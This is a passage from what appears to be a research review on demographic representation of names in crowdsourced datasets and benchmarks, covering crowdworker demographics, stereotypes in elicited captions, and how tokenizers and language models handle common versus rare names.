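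Real data show the same pattern. Hadfield and Konya examined seven rounds of an international survey, each with about 1,000 people. The average distance from the world's population was 0.01 for gender alone and 0.66 for country, gender and age combined. Part of the larger distance was unavoidable, because there were 2,699 combinations and even an ideal sample of 1,000 would have had a distance of 0.21. Bae also found that age and sex each matched official figures in the Korean personas, but the combination of sex and occupation did not.

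Combinations of gender and ethnicity are harder to measure from names, because a reference table may give each name's breakdown by gender and by ethnicity separately. If 40% of people called Jordan are women and 30% are Black, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 12% Black women. That estimate is right only if the same share of Black and non-Black Jordans are women. If all the Black Jordans were men, the correct figure would be zero. Where possible, researchers should use a table that breaks down each name by gender and ethnicity together. Otherwise, they should state that they assumed the two are independent within each name.

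### What to report

Someone else can repeat the measurement only if the researchers report every choice that affects the result. For the original example, with 400 women's mentions and 600 men's, that might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Version 1.0, training stories only: 250 stories by 50 workers |
| Population and reference table | US residents in 2020; 2020 Census first names, published in April 2026 |
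| What was counted | Mentions of first names, with nicknames kept as separate names |
| How names were found | Tagger and version; recall of 0.80 for women's names and 0.90 for men's, from 400 hand-labelled mentions |
| How groups were assigned | Fractional assignment; 200 further mentions not in the table and left out |
| Counts | 320 women's and 540 men's mentions found; 400 and 600 after correction |
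| Size of the gap | Representation ratios of 0.78 and 1.22; total variation distance of 0.11 |
| Uncertainty | Women's share between 33% and 47% (95% range), from 10,000 resamples by worker |
| Repetition | Effective number of names: 40 for women, 5.9 for men |

Counting unmatched mentions in the total can change the conclusion. If the researchers included the 200 unmatched mentions, women's share would fall to 33% and their ratio to 0.65, while men's ratio would fall to 1.02. Women would look even scarcer, and men would no longer look over-represented. Including unmatched mentions partly explains the low ratios in *NameBERT*.

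Miller recommends reporting the number of groups, such as stories or workers, alongside the number of individual items. Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting the date of the reference data, since their own figures on religion were from 2010. Anyone who uses Kullback–Leibler divergence should also state the order of comparison, the base of the logarithm and how they handled zeros.

The most useful thing to publish is a file listing how often each name occurs in each story, with an anonymous ID for the worker who wrote the story. Other researchers could then try a different reference table or rule for assigning groups, and resample by story or by worker. With only the total count for each name, they could still change the table or rule but could not resample.

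## What crowdsourced datasets and benchmarks contain, and why

Most published counts of people in crowdsourced datasets show more men than women, but few are based on names. Researchers have usually counted pronouns, gendered words such as "king" and "queen", or matches in a database of well-known people. The database method works badly on invented characters, who make up most of the people in crowdsourced stories and maths problems.

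### Thirty question-answering benchmarks

Kraft and colleagues conducted the broadest survey. They took the 20 most cited benchmarks still in active use and added the 10 others that appeared most often in reports on leading language models. The first author and an outside expert read the paper behind each benchmark and recorded what it disclosed about the benchmark's creators.

| What the papers report | Number of papers |
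|---|---|
| How the makers selected annotators | 15 of 30 |
| Anything about the annotators' background | 12 of the 29 that used annotators |
| Country | 4 |
| Education | 3 |
| Age, gender or ethnicity | 0 |
| Better social representation as a reason for making the benchmark | 0 |
| Social bias in their own data | 3 |

Researchers usually selected people for skill. Six papers report choosing them by how well they did the task and four by expertise, while three report using whoever was available, such as colleagues. The four papers that name a country or region all name the United States, Canada or North America. Two thirds of the papers use the word "diverse" or "diversity" to describe topics, question types or vocabulary, but none use it to describe people.

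Kraft and colleagues credit only one paper with taking steps towards better representation, though some others at least warn readers about skew. QuAC's documentation mentions a possible bias towards famous men, and the GPQA paper notes that the writers of its graduate-level science questions tended to call scientists "he".

A paper that does not report its workers' gender may still have had a balanced workforce, but no one can test whether the workers' backgrounds explain what they wrote. This is why Kraft and colleagues could not run that test.

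They also matched the people, places and events in 20 of the datasets to Wikidata, then collected the gender, occupation, religion and location recorded there. Their chart of gender balance doesn't give numbers, so for most datasets readers can tell only which gender is more common.

| Benchmark | Entries with a gender | Gender balance | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,027 | Clearly more men | Mostly Western, with a slightly wider spread |
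| TriviaQA | 1,820 | Clearly more men | Mostly Western, with a slightly wider spread |
| SQuAD | 1,173 | Clearly more men | Mostly North America and Western Europe |
| BoolQ | 146 | Clearly more men | US 56%, UK 9%, Canada 2% |
| DROP | 76 | Clearly more men | Mostly North America and Western Europe |
| StrategyQA | 48 | Clearly more men | US 31%, UK 15%, Brazil and Japan 4% each |
| WinoGrande | 477 | Among the closest to even | Mostly North America and Western Europe |
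| HellaSwag | 309 | Among the closest to even | Mostly North America and Western Europe |
| CommonsenseQA | 33 | 28 male, 5 female | Too few to map |

The benchmarks with clearly more men than women all draw on Wikipedia, while WinoGrande, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA test common sense. Some samples are small. The StrategyQA sample has 48 entries, so chance alone could move its gender split by about 14 percentage points either way.

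Kraft and colleagues made a second check of CommonsenseQA that did not depend on Wikidata. They found 179 questions containing "he", "man" or "his" and 49 containing "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". These include a question about a man working on a sculpture and one about a woman finishing washing clothes.

The results on religion are harder to interpret. Fifteen benchmarks had at least 30 entries with a religion, and Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common in 14 of them. Christianity is the largest religion in both the United States and the world, so it would also come first in a representative sample of either.

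The location figures are better evidence. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but accounts for 56% of the location names in BoolQ. The choice of comparison population still matters, because BoolQ's questions come from Google searches in English, and Americans make up far more than 4% of the people who search in English.

### Invented characters in a database of real people

Wikidata suits the mostly real people in TriviaQA and SQuAD better than the characters in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In one problem, a character called Jim watches television and then reads. An entity linker might match him to a real Jim and give him that person's occupation and religion, just as it might mistake a schoolgirl called Miley for the singer.

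This seems to have happened often. GSM8K yielded 602 entries with an occupation and 90 with a religion, although maths problems rarely include either. Kraft and colleagues counted 480 real people and 99 fictional ones in GSM8K, and 893 real people and 365 fictional ones in Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations.

The finding that men's occupations lean towards sport and women's towards entertainment came from GSM8K and WinoGrande. WinoGrande also consists largely of invented situations, so the finding may reflect the occupations of celebrities who happen to share the characters' names. This makes it weak evidence that the benchmarks themselves contain stereotypes.

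The gender results for these datasets are more trustworthy, because a character named Jim who is linked to the wrong person is probably still linked to a man. But they could undercount women, because a character is not counted if her name matches no entry, and Wikipedia has far more biographies of men than of women. Looking up the characters' first names in a census table would avoid both problems.

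### The few direct name counts

Name counts exist for at least two other datasets, MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant) and ReDial (conversations in which people recommend films). *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) matched the words in each against a dictionary of masculine, feminine and gender-neutral names.

| | MASSIVE | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine names | 3,328 | 49,909 |
| Feminine names | 3,554 | 15,528 |
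| Neutral or ambiguous names | 2,618 | 24,748 |
| Feminine share of gendered names | 51.6% | 23.7% |
| Representation ratio for women, if they are 51% of the population | 1.01 | 0.47 |

MASSIVE matches the US population almost exactly. ReDial has a feminine share of 30.4% and a representation ratio of 0.60 when the word "great" is excluded. The dictionary lists "Great" as a masculine name, and people often use the word when recommending films, so it supplied 14,330 of ReDial's masculine "names". Counting it makes ReDial appear to have less than half the women's names expected from the US population.

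Other ordinary words probably remain in all three categories, so even the corrected figure is rough. Part of the gap may also exist because conversations about films mention many real actors and directors.

We found no published count of the names in ROCStories, PersonaChat, Social IQa or GSM8K, four of the best-known crowdsourced datasets. The closest substitutes measure something other than name counts.

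| Dataset | What researchers counted | Female share | Name count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | Protagonists of test stories, by pronoun | 42.5% | None found |
| PersonaChat | Characters, by their descriptions | 51.4% | None found |
| Social IQa | Matches in Wikidata | Charted without a figure | None found |
| GSM8K | Matches in Wikidata | Charted without a figure | None found |

The ROCStories figure comes from the work by Huang and colleagues described earlier. Relative to a population that is 51% female, it gives a representation ratio of 0.83. Most of the stories left out of the figure have first-person narrators. A name count would also miss these narrators unless another character addressed them by name.

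Papers often assert, without counting the names, that GSM8K uses American ones. Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* when explaining why they rewrote its 1,319 test problems for other cultures to see whether models' accuracy changed. They first had a model replace people's names with placeholders, so they could have counted the names with little extra work.

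The claim that GSM8K uses American names is probably right in some sense, but testing it requires a definition of "American name". If the definition is any name shared by at least 100 people in the 2020 Census, then Mohammed and Maria both qualify, and the claim is almost certainly true. A more useful claim would be that GSM8K over-represents names held mostly by white Americans, which a comparison with the census table could test.

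### Stereotypes in captions for unseen photographs

Workers can introduce stereotypes even when someone else chooses the people they write about. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,000 sentence pairs for training software to judge whether one statement follows from another. Workers saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote a new caption that was definitely true, might be true or was definitely false.

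Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, measured which words workers added when the original caption mentioned a particular group. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*w*₁, *w*₂) = log( P(*w*₁, *w*₂) ÷ (P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂)) )

To calculate the PMI, they paired every word in an original caption with every word in the new one. P(*w*₁, *w*₂) is the share of these pairs that have *w*₁ in the original caption and *w*₂ in the new one. P(*w*₁) is the share that have *w*₁ in the original, and P(*w*₂) is the share that have *w*₂ in the new caption. The PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

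The paper ranks words by PMI but doesn't print the values, so here is an example with invented counts. Suppose there are a million word pairs. The original word is "women" in 20,000 of them, the new word is "gossip" in 100, and both are true of 10. Then

PMI = ln( 0.00001 ÷ (0.02 × 0.0001) ) = ln 5 = 1.61

Chance would produce two such pairs, so "gossip" follows "women" five times as often as expected. The ratio inside the logarithm is much like a representation ratio, except that the baseline is chance instead of the population.

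PMI favours rare words. A word that occurs only six times, always in response to "women", gets a higher score than a common word with a strong but imperfect link. This is why the misspelling "wemon" ranks among the top five words for "women". Rudinger and colleagues limited the problem by ignoring pairs that occurred fewer than five times, and tested the top associations for statistical significance.

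The other top words for "women" included "actresses", "husbands" and "gossip", while those for "men" included "supervisors" and "contractors". These workers had also apparently given names to children they couldn't see. "Cindy" was among the top five words for "girl" and "Timmy" among the top five for "boy", although neither link was statistically significant.

The gender stereotypes seemed strongest when workers were asked for a caption that might be true. In these captions, the top words for "men" included "lumberjacks" and "engineers", and those for "women" included "bridesmaids" and "gossiping". Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the freedom of this instruction encouraged stereotypes. This is plausible, since a worker who must guess something about a stranger has little to go on except expectations. However, the researchers compared the three instructions only by reading lists of words,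 and did not measure the difference.

Associations with race were weaker overall, partly because workers who needed a false caption often replaced one ethnic group with another, which filled the lists with names of groups. Individual captions could still express vicious stereotypes that the task did not require. Asked for a definitely false alternative to a caption about an African American man looking at meat outside a building, one worker wrote that a black man was in jail.

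### Settings, topics and source texts

The setting of a task can greatly change the gender balance. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) used a list of paired words such as "king" and "queen" to count gendered words in six dialogue datasets.

| Dataset | Gendered words, as a share of all words | Male words, as a share of gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 0.94% | 73.4% |
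| Reddit | 1.32% | 69.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.08% | 65.9% |
| DailyDialog | 1.02% | 59.0% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 2.07% | 53.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 1.28% | 50.1% |

LIGHT is a text adventure game with a medieval fantasy setting, and ConvAI2 consists of everyday conversations based on PersonaChat. In both, each speaker plays a character described in a short text called a persona. Dinan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge each character's gender from its persona.

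| | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHT characters | 159 | 258 | 1,460 |
| References to women and men in LIGHT personas | 439 | 1,238 | |
| ConvAI2 characters | 1,109 | 1,048 | 4,214 |
| References to women and men in ConvAI2 personas | 1,283 | 1,148 | |

LIGHT has 1.6 times as many male characters as female ones, and its personas refer to men 2.8 times as often as to women. Many of its female characters are defined mainly by their relation to a man, such as "farmer Bob's wife". A name count would miss most of this, because LIGHT usually identifies its characters by role, such as farmer or witch.

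Workers built LIGHT in stages, and stereotypes carried over from one stage to the next. Some workers invented the characters, others described them, and pairs of workers then wrote conversations in those roles. One persona is a wife who cooks and cleans for her husband. When she meets a merchant, the worker playing her talks mainly about cleaning, and the merchant tells her that they should both do their jobs.

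When Dinan and colleagues collected new characters for LIGHT, they asked crowdworkers for "strong and diverse descriptions" and showed them examples such as a woman who was a passionate explorer. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female ones. Dinan and colleagues attribute this to persistent biases among the available workers. But ConvAI2 is also crowdsourced, and its characters are split almost evenly between male and female, so LIGHT's medieval setting probably accounts for much of the gap. Dinan and colleagues also never asked for a specific share of women, which might have worked better than a general request for diversity.

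Topics can have a similar effect. In Mintaka, a set of 20,000 trivia questions, US workers could ask about anything within eight topics, which included sport, politics and history. The President of the United States came up in 565 questions and the Super Bowl in 345. Every president and every Super Bowl player has been a man, so these questions favour men's names whoever writes them.

When a benchmark is based on existing documents, the workers who write its questions may have almost no control over which people it mentions. DROP takes its passages from history articles and reports on National Football League games. Its workers had to ask about the people in the passage, so they could hardly have written questions about as many women as men.

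### Who the workers are

Crowdworkers in the United States differ from the general population, though not always in the same direction. *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022) collected demographic information from 400 of the 516 people who wrote its questions. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) collected the same kind of information from 250 people who wrote short stories in June 2019. Both recruited through Mechanical Turk.

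| | Mintaka writers | Story writers | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| White | 73% | 73% | |
| Black | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 4% | 19% |
| Asian | 10% | 8% | 6% |

Hispanic workers are the most underrepresented group, with representation ratios of about 0.3 and 0.2. Only 2% of the Mintaka writers were under 25, and 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 32% of the population.

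The gender balance of US crowdworkers evidently depends on the year, the task and the filters used in recruiting, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are mostly men. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Difallah and colleagues, in which women made up 55% of US workers on Mechanical Turk and 35% of those in India. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) recruited only highly rated US workers, and 52% were men. Mintaka required 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rating of 98%, which restricted it to very experienced workers.

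Where crowdworkers live can also affect which names a dataset contains. According to *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018), Americans and Indians made up the vast majority of workers on Mechanical Turk, probably because workers elsewhere could only receive pay in gift cards. A dataset open to workers from both countries may contain Indian names because of this payment rule, whatever its makers intended.

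Voluntary surveys also leave gaps. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), annotators who chose not to state their gender produced 46.1% of the annotations. Even so, the paper provides more information than any of the 30 papers that Kraft and colleagues surveyed.

### Would different workers choose different names?

The experiment by Beguš is some evidence against the idea that a more diverse workforce would write about more diverse people. The 250 writers continued a story in which someone creates an artificial human. In one version the creator falls in love with it, and in the other somebody else does. Afterward, they answered questions about their characters and themselves.

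Beguš found no general correlation between a writer's gender and the gender of that writer's characters. Although 56% of the writers were men and 56% of their characters were male, the match was apparently a coincidence. The only significant predictor of the artificial human's gender was which version of the opening the writer had received. Writers made the artificial human female more often when its creator was also its lover.

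Writers' race also correlated poorly with their characters' race. The writers marked 75.2% of the creators and lovers as white and 7% as Black. Beguš reported some smaller patterns, including that Black men made the artificial human male more often than other writers did, and that white women more often wrote about a female creator.

The result applies to names only indirectly. The characters' race came from the questionnaire, and very few of the stories indicated it. A writer could imagine a character as Black but call her Jessica, and a name count would not show this. Many writers used common placeholder names such as John and Jane. Others borrowed names from fiction, including Ava from the film *Ex Machina* and Samantha from *Her*, so the topic probably influenced the names more than the writers' backgrounds did.

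The evidence also comes from a single, unusual plot in which the inventor is traditionally male and the creation female. Only 25 of the writers were Black and 10 Hispanic, too few to detect a moderate link between a writer's race and the race of their characters. Writers might draw on their own families and friends much more if the task asked for a story about an ordinary day.

Even a real link could have a small effect on the whole dataset. Suppose Black writers give 10% of their characters names borne mostly by Black Americans, and other writers give 4% of theirs such names. If 7% of the writers are Black, the dataset's share is

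0.07 × 10% + 0.93 × 4% = 4.4%

Raising the share of Black writers to 13%, their share of the population, would bring this to 4.8%. The calculation assumes that everyone writes the same amount. In a dataset as uneven as ROCStories, the backgrounds of the most prolific writers could matter more than the average background of the group. Mintaka prevented this by limiting each worker to one five-question task for each combination of topic and question type. Nobody could write more than 360 questions, which is under 2% of the dataset.

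So anyone who wants different names would probably do better to change the instructions than the workforce. The instructions would have to be specific, given what happened with LIGHT. Recruiting a wider range of workers has other benefits, such as catching questions that make sense only to Americans.

### The same task given to language models

Replacing the workers with language models did not remove the stereotypes from SNLI. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) almost the same instructions as the original workers and had each write captions for a third of the training set.

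PMI again linked women with domestic life and appearance, and men with sport and work. In GPT-4's captions, the top words for "women" included "dresses", "shopping" and "baking", and those for "men" included "suits", "football" and "gym". There were a few exceptions. For example, when the original caption mentioned a woman, both Llama and Mistral were unusually likely to call her a scientist in a new caption that had to be true.

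This fits the idea that the task itself invites stereotypes, because writers as different as crowdworkers and language models produced similar ones. But the models are not independent evidence, because they learned from text written by people, which may have included SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak checked for copying by comparing each model's captions with the workers' captions for the same photographs. The average word overlap was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models were not simply reproducing the dataset, but they could still have learned its associations.

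The models were also more repetitive than the workers. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its training captions, mostly to contradict the original caption. It wrote about 44,500 captions that had to be false, so the phrase probably appeared in around a fifth of those. A program given only the new captions could correctly identify which instruction had produced them 86% to 96% of the time for the models' captions, compared with 72% for the workers'.

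Proebsting and Poliak found no clear stereotypes for race or age. One possible reason is that race came up much less often in the models' writing than in the workers'. This removes some offensive captions but also leaves fewer people in the dataset whose ethnicity a reader could identify.

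## How name frequency affects tokenizers and internal representations

How often a name occurs in text affects how a language model represents it. A tokenizer usually keeps a common name whole and splits a rare one into pieces. If the text used to build a model rarely mentions a group's names, the tokenizer will split more of them, and the model will also have fewer sentences to learn them from. Researchers have found signs of both effects but have not separated them.

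### How a tokenizer splits a name

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of Emily and Emilee, which most readers would see as two spellings of one name. A tokenizer may represent Emily as a single token and Emilee as two, Emi and lee.

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from the most frequent strings in a sample of text. It starts with single characters, joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, and adds the result to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. Suppose the sample contains only the names "Emily", 90 times, and "Emilee", 5 times, and the vocabulary has room for four new tokens. "Emily" becomes a single token, while "Emilee" is split into three, "Emil", "e" and "e".

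| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E + m | 95 | Em |
| 2 | Em + i | 95 | Emi |
| 3 | Emi + l | 95 | Emil |
| 4 | Emil + y | 90 | Emily |

Emily is now one token, while Emilee is still three: "Emil", "e" and "e". A real tokenizer also learns pieces from other words, so it might learn "lee" from words like "sleep" and split Emilee differently.

For each token, the model learns a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Every training sentence about an Emily can adjust the vector for Emily. Emilee is split into Emi and lee, and other words that contain those tokens use the same vectors, so the model has to combine the two to represent the name.

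A name can be a single token in one model and several in another. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, report that BERT keeps "Nancy" as one token, while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". In GPT-2, the split can also depend on whether a space comes before the name. A name that is also an ordinary word, such as "Grace", may get its own token even if the tokenizer's training text rarely mentions anyone called Grace.

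### Name counts in four early corpora

The early evidence on whose names are rare comes from Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*. They took 3,757 first names from Tzioumis's mortgage table, labelled each with its largest racial group, and used Social Security births from 1990 to label gender. They counted the names in public copies or reconstructions of the text used to train BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet.

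The table shows the median number of occurrences per name. OpenWebText is a recreation of the web pages used to train GPT-2, BookCorpus consists of free online books, and C4 is a cleaned collection of web pages used to train T5.

| Names mostly borne by | OpenWebText | BookCorpus | Wikipedia | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 13,593 | 3,074 | 28,455 | 163,014 |
| Black men | 12,138 | 2,644 | 21,857 | 125,743 |
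| Asian men | 4,172 | 483 | 10,102 | 66,661 |
| Hispanic men | 2,215 | 274 | 8,384 | 30,760 |
| White women | 2,142 | 1,191 | 5,968 | 41,710 |
| Asian women | 1,458 | 378 | 5,660 | 32,257 |
| Black women | 1,034 | 578 | 1,566 | 16,843 |
| Hispanic women | 679 | 219 | 3,372 | 13,149 |

In C4, the typical white man's name occurs 12 times as often as the typical Hispanic woman's name. The paper also states that every group of men's names in C4 has a higher median frequency than every group of women's names, but in its own figures, white women's names have a higher median than Hispanic men's.

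The medians for Black names are the least reliable, because the list has only 37 names for Black women and 32 for Black men, compared with 2,837 white names. They also depend heavily on the source of the names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared lists of distinctively Black names drawn from Tzioumis's table and from the voter tables of Rosenman and colleagues, and found that they share no names. The voter list has names like Jamarcus and Ladarius, which are probably much rarer in web text than the names in Tzioumis's list, which come from mortgage applicants.

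### Dividing by the number of people

These medians do not by themselves show a skew relative to the population, because Wolfe and Caliskan did not divide each name's frequency by the number of people who have it. A name shared by a million people should occur more often than one shared by ten thousand.

A group whose names are more varied will also have a lower median name frequency, even if the text mentions its members just as often. Suppose a corpus mentions women and men a million times each. If the men share 10 equally common names and the women share 25, the median is 100,000 for men's names and 40,000 for women's. American women's names are more varied than men's, which probably explains some of the gender gap in the table.

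The representation ratio makes this adjustment for a single name. Mentions per 1,000 bearers give the same ranking and are easier to calculate. Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Mentions | People with the name | Mentions per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common man's name | 160,000 | 800,000 | 200 |
| A rare woman's name | 13,000 | 50,000 | 260 |

The man's name occurs 12 times as often, but the woman's name occurs more often relative to the number of people who have it. Published medians leave out both the total mentions and the number of people with each name, so researchers can't use them to calculate this ratio for whole groups.

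Even adjusted counts need careful interpretation, since one celebrity can account for much of a name's total. *You are grounded!* (2020) had language models continue sentences that began with a name and "is a", then tested how easily a program could identify the name from the continuation. For the smallest version of GPT-2, the easiest names to identify were Hillary, Bernie and Virginia. Hillary and Bernie suggest politicians, and Virginia is also a state. A high count for Hillary therefore doesn't mean the model has learned much about ordinary people called Hillary.

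Raw counts still matter for the model because whether a tokenizer splits a name depends on how often the string occurs, not on how many people have the name. A rare name may therefore be split even when the corpus includes it in proportion to its share of the population. In such a corpus, Emilee would still appear less often than Emily.

### Frequency, context and unpleasant words

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether the models represent rarer names differently. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

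| Correlation of a name's frequency with | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a single token | 0.835 | 0.772 | 0.630 | 0.792 |
| Similarity across contexts, strongest layer | −0.693 | −0.703 | −0.574 | −0.763 |
| Pleasant associations, longer word lists (non-white names) | 0.492 | −0.011 | 0.020 | −0.139 |
| Pleasant associations, shorter word lists (non-white names) | −0.021 | −0.022 | 0.229 | 0.020 |

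Byte-pair encoding would lead one to expect the link with single tokens. In BERT, 61.9% of white men's names were single tokens, compared with 8.1% of Black women's names. The paper reports that white men's names had the highest rate in every model, but its GPT-2 figures are 53.5% for white men's names and 54.1% for Black women's names. The 54.1% may have a misplaced decimal point, since 2 of the 37 names would be 5.4%.

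To measure how similar a name's vectors are across contexts, the researchers collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor and replaced it with each of the other names. After the first layer, a model's vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. For each name, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, between every pair of its 1,000 vectors and averaged the results. Rare names had higher averages, meaning their vectors changed less between sentences.

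Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models overfit rare names, relying too much on the few training sentences that contained them. As further evidence, they found that the vectors of rare names moved further from their starting point through the layers than those of common names. But splitting names into pieces could produce part of the pattern on its own. The piece "lee" in "Emilee" always follows "Emi", so some of its context is the same in every sentence. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of having few training examples.

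The association with unpleasant words is much weaker evidence. For each name, the researchers calculated

score = (average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words) ÷ standard deviation of all these similarities

In BERT, rarer non-white names had more unpleasant associations, with a correlation of 0.492 when measured using lists of 25 words. The correlation disappeared with lists of 8 words, and GPT-2 showed no link with either length. Citing 0.492 as a general finding about language models would therefore be a mistake.

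In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more closely it was linked to family rather than career, with a correlation of −0.553 between frequency and association with career. More frequent names therefore did not always have better associations, and more mentions seem to have strengthened the stereotype.

### Separating token length from group

Tokenizers split minority names more often, so a model could treat these names differently because of the split, the group, or both. An and Rudinger compared names that differ only in tokenization or only in demographic group. They chose 686 names from the voter tables and sorted them by race or ethnicity, gender, and whether BERT's tokenizer gave them one, two or three tokens. Most of the 24 combinations had 30 names, but only 7 Asian men's names had three tokens.

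The researchers put the names into questions from Social IQa, a dataset about everyday social situations, and generated millions of wrong answers. For each name, they recorded how often BERT chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With Nichelle, for example, BERT chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or 3.4%. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of the words that BERT tended to associate with it.

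A simple program then sorted names from two sets by their profiles. It averaged three profiles from each set and assigned every name to the set with the closer average. If BERT represented the two sets alike, the program would be right about half the time. It was nearly always right for most pairs of sets, including Black and white women's names that were all single tokens. It could also separate names from the same group that had different numbers of tokens, but it could not reliably tell single-token Asian men's names from single-token Asian women's names.

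The results were similar but weaker for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. So equal tokenization would probably not make models treat every group's names alike. It is less clear whether token length itself matters, because the researchers did not match the names by frequency in the training text. Names with three tokens are generally rarer than names with one, and that rarity may explain the effect. Near-perfect sorting shows that the profiles differ consistently, but not that the differences are large or harmful.

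### Whose names are single tokens now

Nayeem and Rafiei published a much larger test in September 2026, using a method they call NameTrace. They collected 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, and ran them through the tokenizers of 12 models. Several models share a tokenizer, so there were eight distinct patterns of splitting. At least one tokenizer kept 23,095 of the names as a single token, and all 12 models' tokenizers did so for 4,052.

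The group comparison covered the 7,469 names with at least 100 bearers, at least 70% of them in one gender and one racial group. Overall, 49.8% of men's names and 25.7% of women's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

| Names mostly borne by | Names tested | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
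| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The researchers then estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that a name is a single token divided by the chance that it isn't.

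| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Men's names with women's | 3.36 | 2.98 to 3.78 |
| Asian names with white | 1.55 | 1.26 to 1.91 |
| Hispanic names with white | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Black names with white | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| More common names (by one standard deviation) | 2.94 | 2.74 to 3.15 |
| Longer names (by one standard deviation) | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.55 |

An odds ratio of 3.36 means that the odds of being a single token are 3.36 times as high for a man's name as for a woman's name of the same length, frequency and racial group. If the woman's name has a 25% chance of being a single token, its odds are 1 to 3. The man's name then has odds of 1.12 to 1, or a 53% chance, which makes it about 2.1 times as likely to be a single token, not 3.36 times.

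A tokenizer has no information about anyone's gender or race, so the remaining gaps must come from something the controls missed. The most likely candidate is how often each name occurs in the text from which the tokenizer learned its vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for how many people have each name, but not for this frequency. If that text mentions the average man more often than the average woman, more men's names will have their own tokens than their number of bearers would predict. The 3.36 may therefore be indirect evidence of the skew that Wolfe and Caliskan's medians could not establish. But part of it probably arises because many men's first names, such as Jackson and Carter, are also surnames.

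The higher odds for Asian names may have a similar explanation. Before the adjustment, Asian and white names had almost the same rate, at 46.4% and 47.2%. Many Asian names are rare in Florida but common in text from the rest of the world. They are also short. An and Rudinger found an average of 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic names. Although the analysis controls for length, a short name is more likely to also be an ordinary word. A name passed the test if any of eight versions, with different capitals and spacing, was a single token, so a name like An or My could pass because of the English word.

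A stricter count included only names that are a single token in their normal capitalised form after a space. This roughly halved the number of single-token names in some tokenizers and reduced DeepSeek's from 4,998 to zero. The zero looks more like a fault in the test than a real property of the tokenizer, since it would mean that not even "John" is a single token in the middle of a sentence.

### Two hundred matched pairs

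To find out whether splitting a name makes a difference inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 single-token names with 200 names of two or three tokens, using 25 pairs from each group in the table above. The names in each pair were similar in number of bearers, length and strength of association with their group. The researchers used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

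They gave three models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, an identical description of a candidate under each name. The prompt ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". At a layer partway through the model, they estimated the probability of each adjective on a short list and calculated

score = sum of (probability of adjective × weight of adjective)

For a fellowship application, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. In a medical case, a higher score meant more concern about the patient, so "worried" had a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one.

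The table shows the average score for single-token names minus the score for split names.

| Task | Three models, partway through | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Three models, at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Medical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

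Moving 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" would produce a gap of about 0.131. The average gap was positive for all four tasks in all eight groups, and results from the first half of the pairs predicted those from the second half well, so a few odd names did not produce the pattern.

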